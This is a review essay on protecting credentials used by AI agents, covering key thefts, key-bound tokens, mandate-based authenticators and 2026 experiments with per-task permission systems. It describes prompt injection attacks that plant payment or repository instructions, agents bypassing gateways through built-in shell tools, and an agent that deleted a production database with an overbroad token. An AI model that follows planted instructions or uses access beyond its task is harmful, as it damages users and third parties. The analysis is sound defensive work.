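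ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* reports that attackers stole API keys from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and used them for weeks. METR wasn't paying for the usage, so no bill revealed the theft. A spending limit at the provider would have capped the losses even if nobody had noticed the theft, but at the time METR had no way to set one on the keys.

Other collections of secrets have also been compromised. Kenney and colleagues cite a June 2024 warning from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and applications, after it detected unauthorized access to secrets that users had stored with it. Credentials held by a server were among the things taken in the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face.

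Keys are not necessarily safer on laptops, where the npm worms collected thousands. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10,000 developers each have a 2% annual chance of losing a key from their own machine, and that a hosted broker has a 1% annual chance of a break-in that exposes all their keys. On average, 200 keys a year would leak from the laptops and 100 from the broker. But a break-in at the broker would leak all 10,000 at once, and a store of 10,000 keys is worth far more effort to an attacker than any one laptop. A broker on the developer's own machine avoids this concentration, but each developer must then keep the broker separate from the agent, which a hosted service does automatically.

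### Tokens that work only with a private key

A broker has to guard bearer tokens because a copied token works anywhere. eSecurity Planet's *Hackers Are Hijacking Claude Accounts and Burning Through Paid Usage* (2026) describes malware that copied active Claude login sessions from people's devices, which let the attackers spend the victims' paid usage without a password. A key-bound token is meant to make such a copy useless.

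DPoP, short for "demonstrating proof of possession", is an OAuth standard for this, published in 2023 as RFC 9449. It works as follows:

1. Dana's program creates a private key and a matching public key. When it asks for an access token, it signs a short statement with the private key and includes the public one.
2. The authorization server issues a token tied to a fingerprint of the public key.
3. With every API request, the program sends the token and a newly signed proof. The proof contains the method and web address of the request, the time, a unique number and a hash of the token.
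4. The API verifies the signature, compares the key with the fingerprint and checks that the proof is recent and matches the request.

A thief who has only the token can't produce the proof in step 3. But the proof doesn't cover the request body, so in a GraphQL API the program would sign the same method and address for `addDomain` as for `volumeDelete`. DPoP shows that the sender has the right key, but the API still has to check what the token permits.

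The standard also doesn't specify where to store the private key. If the key is in a file beside the token, malware can copy both. Many computers have secure hardware, such as a TPM chip or Apple's Secure Enclave, that can create a private key and sign with it without ever releasing it. Malware can still request signatures while it is running on the machine, and Ganesan notes that most desktop operating systems cannot prove which process made such a request.

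Hardware-bound keys would therefore have made the npm worms' stolen tokens useless on the attackers' computers, although the malware could still have tried to publish from the infected computers. They would not have helped PocketOS, because its agent was running on the machine that held the token.

### The Agent Authenticator

Ganesan's Agent Authenticator, proposed in November 2026, combines hardware-bound keys with limits on what they may sign. He starts from passkeys, which replace a website password with a separate key pair for each site. The browser determines which site is asking, so a fake site cannot obtain a signature for the real one. A passkey also needs a person's gesture at every use, so an agent working alone cannot use one.

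In the new design, the authenticator, a separate program, controls a hardware key for each agent-service pair. The harness uses the live encrypted connection to report which service the agent is connected to, and the model cannot substitute another name. This moves the destination check, which CredLeakBench found so unreliable, into ordinary code.

Dana first signs a mandate with her own passkey. It lists the services and actions the agent may use, in the format of Rich Authorization Requests, along with the actions that need fresh approval, whether the agent may delegate, and an expiry time. Suppose that her mandate lets the agent add domains to `shop` until 18:00, and remove them if she approves each removal:

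| The agent asks to | What the authenticator does |
|---|---|
| Add a domain | Signs, because the mandate covers it |
| Remove a domain | Shows the exact action on Dana's phone, and signs only after she approves with her passkey |
| Delete a volume | Refuses |

Dana's approval is a signature over that one removal, so the agent can't reuse it for another. Crane asked for this kind of confirmation after the PocketOS deletion.

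The hosting company then checks for itself that the request is meant for it, that the signature is valid and new, that a counter has gone up since the last request, that the mandate is still in force and permits the action, and that Dana's approval is attached if the action needs one. If these checks pass, it issues a short-lived access token bound to the agent's key with DPoP. It should limit this token to the action it has just checked, because otherwise Dana could approve the removal of one domain and the agent would receive a token that could remove them all.

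These checks make the design stronger than an ordinary broker, because a faulty or bypassed authenticator on the laptop isn't enough on its own to get a request approved. The company can also tell the agent's requests from Dana's, and its records show whose mandate the agent was using.

Nobody has built a full version. Ganesan reports no measurements of speed or usability, and his security analysis is informal. He judges that the design would have blocked the Nx theft because the machine would have held no credentials to collect. But the machine would hold none only after the developer had replaced every password, token and key on it, including those for services that support nothing better. For those services, the authenticator can fall back to acting as a broker, obtaining an ordinary token and keeping it from the model.

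Dana may also stop reading the messages on her phone. Ganesan requires fresh approval only for actions listed in the mandate, but acknowledges that user studies are needed to see whether people review them carefully. The habit of clicking "Yes, and don't ask again" suggests that many won't.

The larger obstacle is that services have to enforce the mandates. A mandate for adding domains limits an agent only if the hosting company distinguishes that action from others and checks that the mandate allows it. Railway would have to do much the same work to offer a token limited to domains, which would protect customers right away, without new hardware, phones or standards.

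### Gold's case for trusting the agent

Many experienced developers would find all this excessive, and Gold (2026) argues that view well in *I trust my coding agents with production secrets now*. He has run servers for decades, and he lets his agents use his SSH keys, the password programs use to access his email, and his login tokens for AI services. When a program needs a secret, a command fetches it by name from a vault. This usually keeps the value out of the agent's context, but the agent can still read it.

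His main reason is productivity. An agent with production access can investigate an outage, read the logs, deploy a fix and check that it worked. Without that access, he has to do those steps himself. He compares the agent to an inexperienced colleague, who might also install malware or fall for a phishing message but still needs access to do the job. He also thinks the best current models are hard to trick. He limits this trust to his own codebase and says that opening a random GitHub project with the same access would be a very bad idea.

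Gold is right that a broker offers little protection if it only hides the key. An agent that never sees his SSH key but gets an administrator's shell on the production server can still erase the server. He grants that a proxy can limit access, keep records and make revocation easier, but says this matters little if the agent still has full control at the other end. His argument supports narrower permissions as much as it counts against hidden keys. Gold accepts least privilege as an ideal but doubts that anyone can yet apply it without constantly getting in the agent's way.

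Gold's trust in the models addresses only part of the danger. The PocketOS agent ran a flagship model and deleted the database by mistake, without anyone tricking it. Gold runs his agents in containers partly because they sometimes delete the wrong directory, but a container does not protect a production server that the agent can log in to.

A trusted codebase also contains packages that other people wrote. If one of them contains malware, as Nx did, the malware can act without tricking the model. In Gold's setup, it could presumably run inside the agent's container and fetch secrets with the same command the agent uses.

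Better models will make mistakes rarer, but developers will also give them more to do. Suppose that an agent makes a disastrous mistake once in 100,000 tasks, an invented and fairly generous figure. At 50 tasks a day, the chance of at least one disaster in a year is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^18,250 ≈ 17%.

If a new model halves the error rate and the developer runs twice as many agents, the overall chance of an error stays the same. Gold says that expecting agents to always need tight controls is a bet against continued improvement in the models. Losing that bet would do little harm, because he can widen a permission in a minute if the models turn out as well as he hopes.

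The comparison with a new colleague also supports giving agents their own accounts. A company normally gives a new employee an account that it can limit, monitor and close, whereas Gold's agents use his personal keys. He could keep most of the productivity he describes by giving them one account that can read logs and metrics and another that can start a deployment and roll it back. Neither account needs an administrator's shell. Some outages will require one, and he could then grant it for an hour, which would take him a few minutes during the outage.

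Whether those minutes are worth it depends partly on who a mistake would harm. Gold can reasonably take this risk with his own servers and email, but the car renters affected by the PocketOS deletion had no say in what access the agent had.

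## Experiments with permissions issued per task or per call

Gold doubts that anyone can limit an agent to what it needs without constantly getting in its way. Several experiments from 2026 tested this by having software work out permissions for each task or tool call. They measured how much access the software removed or how many attacks it blocked, and most also measured how much legitimate work it stopped.

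### Predicting what a task will need

A company often gives an agent every permission that its department might ever use. Noyan, in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, proposed computing a smaller set for each task. The design grants a permission only if three sources agree:

- a role ceiling, which is a fixed list for each department,
- a classifier, which reads the task description and predicts the permissions it needs,
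- a list of forbidden combinations, based on the company's written policy.

Noyan then evaluated the design on 600 task descriptions that a language model had written for an invented company with six departments. Each description is labeled with the minimum permissions the task needs, out of 15 such as reading the database or sending email outside the company. An independent expert's labels agreed almost perfectly with these (Cohen's κ = 0.967, where 1 is perfect agreement). Noyan trained the classifier on 500 of the tasks and tested it on the other 100.

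To measure exposure, he gave each permission a weight of 3, 2 or 1 according to its risk. The list has four high-risk permissions, eight medium ones and three low ones, so an agent that holds them all has an exposure of

4 × 3 + 8 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 31.

If a task needs one high-risk and one low-risk permission, a perfect system leaves 4 points and removes 27, or 87%.

| What limits the agent | Weighted exposure removed | Tasks denied something they needed |
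|---|---|---|
| Role ceiling | 27.9% | 2% |
| Classifier | 84.2% | 21% |
| Role ceiling and classifier | 84.4% | 23% |
| Both, plus forbidden combinations | 84.4% | 23% |

Before the experiments, Noyan set two conditions for using the system to block tasks. The system had to deny a needed permission in fewer than 10% of tasks and reach an average precision of at least 0.90, where precision is the share of granted permissions that the task needed. None of the settings he tried met both conditions.

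The exposure figure does not reflect this failure because it counts every permission removed, including those a task needed. An agent with no permissions would score 100%. With the classifier alone, an average of 4.9 points remained per task, of which only about 0.5 were unnecessary, so even a perfect classifier would have scored only about 85%. Noyan's classifier can therefore barely improve on this measure, although a fifth of the tasks would have failed or needed someone to step in. The extra 0.2 points from the role ceiling were also a mistake, since they came from two tasks that needed the permission it removed.

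The classifier has 355 million parameters and took about 14 minutes to train on one graphics card. Noyan also tested Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger general model, by giving it six examples. It denied needed permissions in only 11% of tasks but granted nearly twice as much unnecessary access as the classifier.

A better classifier may not help much, because some of the permissions are too coarse. Permission to read the database, which accounted for 34% of the weighted excess, covers both harmless and confidential records, so no classifier can grant access to one without the other. When Noyan used a fixed list of rules to decide on external email, the share of tasks denied a permission fell from 21% to 18%, and precision rose. Railway's tokens are also too coarse. They cover both domains and volumes, so predicting that a task needs only domains would not produce a token limited to domains.

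All 600 tasks are legitimate, and no agent carried them out, so the experiment doesn't show how many attacks the system would stop. Noyan acknowledges that someone who can alter the task description can also make the classifier grant more permissions.

### Forbidden combinations

An agent allowed to read private data and write in public can leak that data without exceeding either permission, as the GitHub attacks showed. Noyan's third source is meant to prevent this. One of his rules removes web access from an agent that can read the database, except in the data department, where analysts legitimately use both.

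When the rules ran after the classifier, they had nothing to remove. Noyan also tested the rules without the classifier, to simulate an attacker getting past it, and applied them to each department's full role ceiling. They cut exposure by 11.5% to 13.6% in three departments and did not reduce it in the other three. But they blocked 6% of legitimate tasks in engineering, 22% in security and 31% in the data department.

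All 28 blocked tasks in the data department needed web access. The department may also read uploaded files, and another rule forbids combining the two, so the agent lost web access even though none of these tasks involved an uploaded file. Across all departments, 56 of the 57 blocked tasks used at most one permission from the forbidden pair. Noyan concludes that the system should refuse one permission only after the agent has used the other, but he didn't test this.

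Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, did. His system keeps a history *H* of the kinds of action an agent has taken in a session. If *X* is the set of forbidden pairs, it refuses a new action *a* when

{*a*, *h*} ∈ *X* for some *h* in *H*.

An agent that has read a confidential document can then no longer send external email, but one that has only read public pages can.

Muruaga tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office tasks while attackers plant instructions in the data they read. He inserted the attacker's tool call himself after the agent's first legitimate call, so the result doesn't depend on how easily a particular model is fooled. Depending on the domain, 75% to 100% of attempts to send data out succeeded without the system, and none succeeded with it. Some attacks need only one harmful action, such as a deletion, so no rule about pairs can stop them. To counter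 these, the system compares each action with a purpose declared at the start, which reduced the success rate of destructive attacks from 38.6% to 4.0%.

The restrictions reduced task completion by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in another. Many ordinary tasks consist of reading something confidential and sending a message about it, and a rule based only on kinds of action can't distinguish them from leaks.

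The history also ends with the session, and Muruaga assumes that an attacker cannot operate across sessions. That is a strong assumption on a developer's machine. An agent could copy private text into a project file in one session, and an agent in a later session could publish the file with no record of where the text came from.

### One payment through AgentCap

AgentCap decides separately whether to allow each call. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao give a banking policy as an example. Suppose Dana asks her agent to pay 84 euros to her electricity company, and one of her past transactions contains a planted instruction to pay someone else.

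The agent first asks to read her balance, which the policy requires before any payment. It then proposes a call to `send_money` with a recipient, an amount and a declared purpose, `pay_bill`. A policy engine outside the model checks seven conditions:

| Condition | Dana's payment | The attacker's payment |
|---|---|---|
| AgentCap has not locked the agent out | Passes | Passes |
| The policy lists this tool | Passes | Passes |
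| The policy allows the declared purpose | Passes | Passes |
| The agent's trust score is at least 0.8 | Passes | Passes |
| The agent holds a valid permission to read the balance | Passes | Passes |
| It holds no permission that conflicts with payments | Passes | Passes |
| The recipient appears in a trusted source | Passes | **Fails** |

The model supplies the declared purpose, so a misled agent can also describe the attacker's payment as a bill. AgentCap distinguishes the two payments by checking the recipient. It records which values came from Dana's request and which came from free text in the transactions, and rejects a recipient that appears only in the free text.

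If every condition holds, the engine signs a token that allows one payment within the next 30 seconds. The agent presents the token to a gateway, which verifies the signature, expiry time, remaining number of calls and agent's identity. The gateway also checks that the token hasn't been revoked and that its action and resource match the call, then forwards the call to the bank's MCP server.

The published list of token fields includes the action and resource but not the recipient. The gateway therefore has to rely on the wrapper, which passes along the agent's calls, to send the recipient the policy engine approved. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao treat the wrapper as trusted, but adding the approved recipient to the token would remove the need for that trust with little overhead.

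### AgentCap's results and the comparison with Progent

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran AgentCap with two OpenAI models on two benchmarks of planted instructions, AgentDojo and InjecAgent. The last column compares results on tasks without an attack.

| Benchmark and model | Successful attacks, without and with AgentCap | Tasks completed under attack, without and with | Change in ordinary tasks completed |
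|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% → 5.1% | 73.6% → 74.9% | −3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% → 0% | 75.7% → 75.0% | −7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% → 8.6% | 74.1% → 62.2% | −11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% → 0% | 73.0% → 65.4% | −5.9 points |

Each figure comes from a single run. The benchmarks have 949 and 1,054 attacks, so chance cannot explain such large falls in attack success. They have only 97 and 51 ordinary tasks, and the losses in the last column amount to between three and seven tasks, so another run could easily put them in a different order.

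The attacks that still succeeded with GPT-4o fall into three groups. Some only required the model to write something, which involves no tool call. Others used an argument that the policy didn't protect, and the rest used a field whose source nobody had labelled. AgentCap enforced its rules correctly in the last two groups, but the rules had gaps.

Issuing a token took about 0.07 milliseconds and checking it took about 0.08, which is negligible compared with the seconds a model takes to answer.

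Writing the policies took much more work, which the timings don't include. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote a policy for each AgentDojo domain, using the tool descriptions and the benchmark's own user tasks. They froze the policies before the runs and included no rules against particular attacks, so the test against attacks was fair. But they had already allowed for the purposes of the legitimate tasks in the test. Policy writers can't see a developer's future requests in advance, so AgentCap would probably refuse more legitimate calls in practice.

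In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes the rules for each task and revises them as the agent learns more. A solver, a program that can decide whether one set of logical rules permits more than another, compares each revision with the previous rules. Revisions that only remove permissions take effect automatically. Those that add any need approval, so a misled model can propose a broader rule but cannot approve it.

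Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao report that GPT-4o completed 68.0% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks and 59.6% under attack with Progent, compared with 78.4% and 74.9% with AgentCap. They also found that more attacks succeeded against Progent than the 5.1% that succeeded against AgentCap. Shi and colleagues, however, had measured a 1.0% attack success rate for Progent with the same model, and little loss of completed tasks.

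The setups differed; for example, Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao restored two attack tasks that Progent's released code disables. Each team also tested its own system against a rival's and found its own to be better. Hand-written rules for known tasks should beat rules that a model has to invent on the spot. The comparison is little help in judging which system would suit a developer who has no time to write policies.

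### Which source may fill which field

AgentCap checks whether a protected value appears anywhere in trusted material. *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) proposes IntentCap, which goes further by allowing only one source to fill each part of a permission. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to extract tables from two PDF files and then open one GitHub issue in a named repository, but hidden text in one of the PDFs names a different repository.

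| Part of the permission | Source that may fill it | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal, files, destination, approvals | The user's request | Two PDFs and one repository |
| Procedure | Skills, manuals and system rules | Extract, save, report |
| Available tool and its arguments | The tool's description | Creating an issue |
| Observed values | Files and tool results | Table contents |

A language model combines these into a lease, a permission for one operation that expires after use. The model may choose fewer files or a shorter lifetime than the user allowed, but it can't add a destination. It also has to point to the place in the user's request where the repository's name appears. A deterministic program checks the pointer and the rest of the lease before the agent acts. If the model took the repository's name from the hidden text, that name won't be in the user's request, and the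 program rejects the lease.

This also prevents accidents. If a skill returned a PDF's contents as one long string and the agent mistook a table heading for the repository name, the program would refuse that.

Zheng and colleagues tested the checker by replaying recorded actions from four benchmarks. It accepted none of 3,746 security-sensitive actions that violated the rules, and passed 2,554 of 2,556 applicable checks on legitimate ones. When they treated all four sources of field values as equally trusted, the checker wrongly accepted 3,593 of 3,823 actions it should have refused, or 94%. Nearly all of its correct refusals on these examples therefore depend on distinguishing between sources, as expected, since planted instructions cause the wrong source to fill a field.

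A replay doesn't include an agent that reacts to a refusal, so it can't show how many tasks an agent would finish. Zheng and colleagues leave tests with a live agent to future work, along with tests of speed and of attacks on the source labels. The prototype labels text by where it arrives, treating what the user types as the user's intent but not what a tool returns. If the user pastes in a document, the prototype can't determine whose words it contains and doesn't let it fill fields such as the destination. This is safe, but developers often paste error messages and instructions from colleagues.

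The rules also allow the issue's text to come from the PDFs, because the task requires it. If the repository is public and a PDF is confidential, the lease would permit the PDF's contents to leak.

### A wrapper can only check the calls it receives

AgentCap's guarantee holds only if the agent cannot bypass the wrapper and gateway. Kodathala (2026) tested such a bypass with his similar system, *aiAuthZ*. He connected two agent programs to its gateway but left their built-in shell, file and web tools switched on. The agents used the built-in tools to perform the sensitive action without going through the gateway. Progent has the same weakness when it runs as a separate proxy, although developers can build it into the agent's own code to cover built-in tools.

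Let *P*(*c*) be the actions that a credential *c* permits at the service, and *W* the actions that the wrapper permits. If only the wrapper holds *c*, the agent can do

*P*(*c*) ∩ *W*.

If the agent can also read *c* from a file, it can do everything in *P*(*c*), regardless of the rules for *W*. The PocketOS agent could do this because it had a shell and an account-wide token, so AgentCap would not have received its call and could not have refused it.

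IntentCap adds an operating-system layer that can restrict files, programs and network connections, which makes it harder for an agent to bypass than a wrapper around its tools. But a rule that permits connections to Railway normally can't allow a request to add a domain while blocking one to delete a volume, because both go to the same address inside an encrypted connection. Kodathala's strongest remedy is a credential broker, which keeps the credential *c* out of the agent's reach.

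A service that owns the data receives every request for it, but it lacks some of what the wrapper knows:

| Question | Wrapper beside the agent | Service that owns the data |
|---|---|---|
| Does the user's task call for this action? | Can compare them | Usually doesn't know the task |
| Did the recipient's name come from planted text? | Can track it | Sees only the name |
| Does this volume belong to production? | Has to ask the service | Knows |
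| Does a request from the shell with a raw key get checked? | No | Yes |

A bank cannot detect AgentCap's attacker from the payment alone, because the request comes from Dana's account and names a valid recipient. The wrapper's check is therefore useful even when the service checks permissions well. But on a developer's machine, the service's limit should come first, because it still applies if the agent bypasses the wrapper. Muruaga also says his system is meant to work alongside a service's own authorization.

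Noyan's design can get closer to a server-side limit than AgentCap's. Each of his permissions corresponds to a type of credential, and the system withholds the credentials for permissions it hasn't granted. The agent can't get around a missing credential unless it finds another copy. For example, such a system could request a GitHub app token that can only read issues in one repository, and GitHub's server would enforce the limit.

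A bank could in principle check AgentCap's tokens itself, because anyone with the right public key can verify their signatures. The bank would also need to know which tokens had been revoked or used up, and nobody has tried having a bank do these checks.

Wrappers are also less common in practice than the research systems might suggest. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) examined the public code of LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the agent toolkit from the payment company Stripe. All of them let a developer choose which tools an agent has, but by default none checks whether the values in a call, such as the account that will receive a refund, are allowed. Stripe's servers do enforce limits on its keys, but not on individual transactions.

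A wrapper also adds code that must be correct. An early version of Mellafe Zuvic's checker let a payment through if the amount was NaN ("not a number"). A greater-than comparison with NaN is always false, so the test for amounts over the limit didn't catch it.

### How far office benchmarks resemble coding

AgentDojo's tasks involve banking, travel, Slack and office work. Their tools have named arguments, such as a recipient, that a policy can protect one by one, whereas a coding agent's shell takes a single string. A wrapper can match the command `npm test`, but, as with pytest, permission to run it lets the agent run any code in the project. The low attack rates in these experiments therefore don't apply to an agent with a shell.

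Attack success rates without a defence also vary widely. GPT-5.4, running without extra reasoning, followed a third of AgentDojo's planted instructions in Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's test. In Kodathala's test on the banking tasks, none of 20 attacks succeeded against Anthropic's Fable 5 or Google's Gemini 3 Flash, even without a defence. But in the runs with his gateway, the models made seven calls that served the attacker, including payments and two password changes, and the gateway blocked them all. Kodathala also tested Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on eight scenarios, with five tries at each, and in four of them it attempted the dangerous call at least once. The attacks were fixed in advance in all these tests except Mellafe Zuvic's, where another model got 40 attempts and could read the reasons for each refusal. None of its 29 unauthorized calls got through.

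### What a wrongly refused permission costs

Suppose Dana's agent does 50 tasks a day. If Noyan's combined system made mistakes at the same rate on her tasks as on his, it would deny something the agent needed in 11 or 12 of them. She might tolerate that many interruptions for a week before trying to turn them off.

Even a sensible rule can block legitimate work. Kodathala's banking policy allowed payments only to known recipients, so it blocked a legitimate first payment to a new one. That single failure reduced completion of ordinary tasks from 100% to 80%, which implies that there were only about five tasks, so the percentage means little. The problem still matters because people occasionally need to pay someone new.

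In Noyan's experiments, granting permissions more readily helped more tasks get the access they needed, but it also gave agents more access they didn't need. His classifier grants a permission when its confidence exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold raised the share of tasks that got everything they needed from 79% to 84%, but it also raised average unnecessary access from 0.53 to 0.97 points. For Haiku, the last step, from 89% to 90% of tasks, more than doubled average unnecessary access, from 1.26 to 2.88 points.

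Asking a person avoids this trade-off if the questions are rare. Only 6% of Progent's rule changes on AgentDojo added permissions and needed approval. But if Dana's agent made ten changes per task and ran 50 tasks a day, she would still get 30 questions daily and would soon approve them without reading. Shi and colleagues anticipated this, so their main test assumes a user who approves everything. In that test 1.0% of attacks succeeded, while none did when a person reviewed the rules properly. The 1.0% rate is encouraging, but when the user approves everything, protection depends on the model that proposes the rules, which the approval step was meant to avoid.

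Approval for one task has an advantage over a broader standing token because any excess permission Dana grants ends with the task, whereas a token she has widened out of annoyance may stay on her disk for a year. The refusal should name the missing permission and offer it for the current task only.

AgentCap's trust score could make wrong refusals worse. By default an agent starts at 0.8, each refusal multiplies its score by 0.7, and each normal call closes 1% of the gap to 1. One refusal therefore lowers the score to 0.56. The example policy requires 0.8 for a payment, so the agent would need 79 normal calls before it could pay anyone:

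1 − 0.44 × 0.99⁷⁹ ≈ 0.80.

If the agent corrects the recipient and immediately tries again, AgentCap refuses the request because of the low score and lowers the score further. After a third refusal the score is 0.27, and the agent loses all its permissions. This is a reasonable response to an attacker probing for gaps, but an agent that misunderstood one field would be treated the same way. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao varied these settings in 23 ways without blocking a legitimate request, but each trial included only one legitimate request, so the trials couldn't reveal this problem.

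Complicated rules can also forbid things by accident. AgentCap's own analysis tool found that no agent could ever obtain the permission to delete customers in its example customer service policy, which had only eight permissions. One rule required the agent to hold another permission first, and a second rule forbade holding the two together. The tool found the conflict before anyone used the policy.

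None of these experiments measured what an agent does after a refusal when it can reach a broader credential. AgentCap returns the reason for a refusal so that the agent can look for a permitted alternative. In a benchmark, the only alternatives are other tools that AgentCap also checks, but on a developer's laptop the alternatives include any token in a file the agent can read. The PocketOS agent had run into a credential problem before it used the domain token to delete the volume. A system that refuses a fifth of all tasks would put agents in that situation much more often, so Dana should remove the broad credentials before she turns it on.
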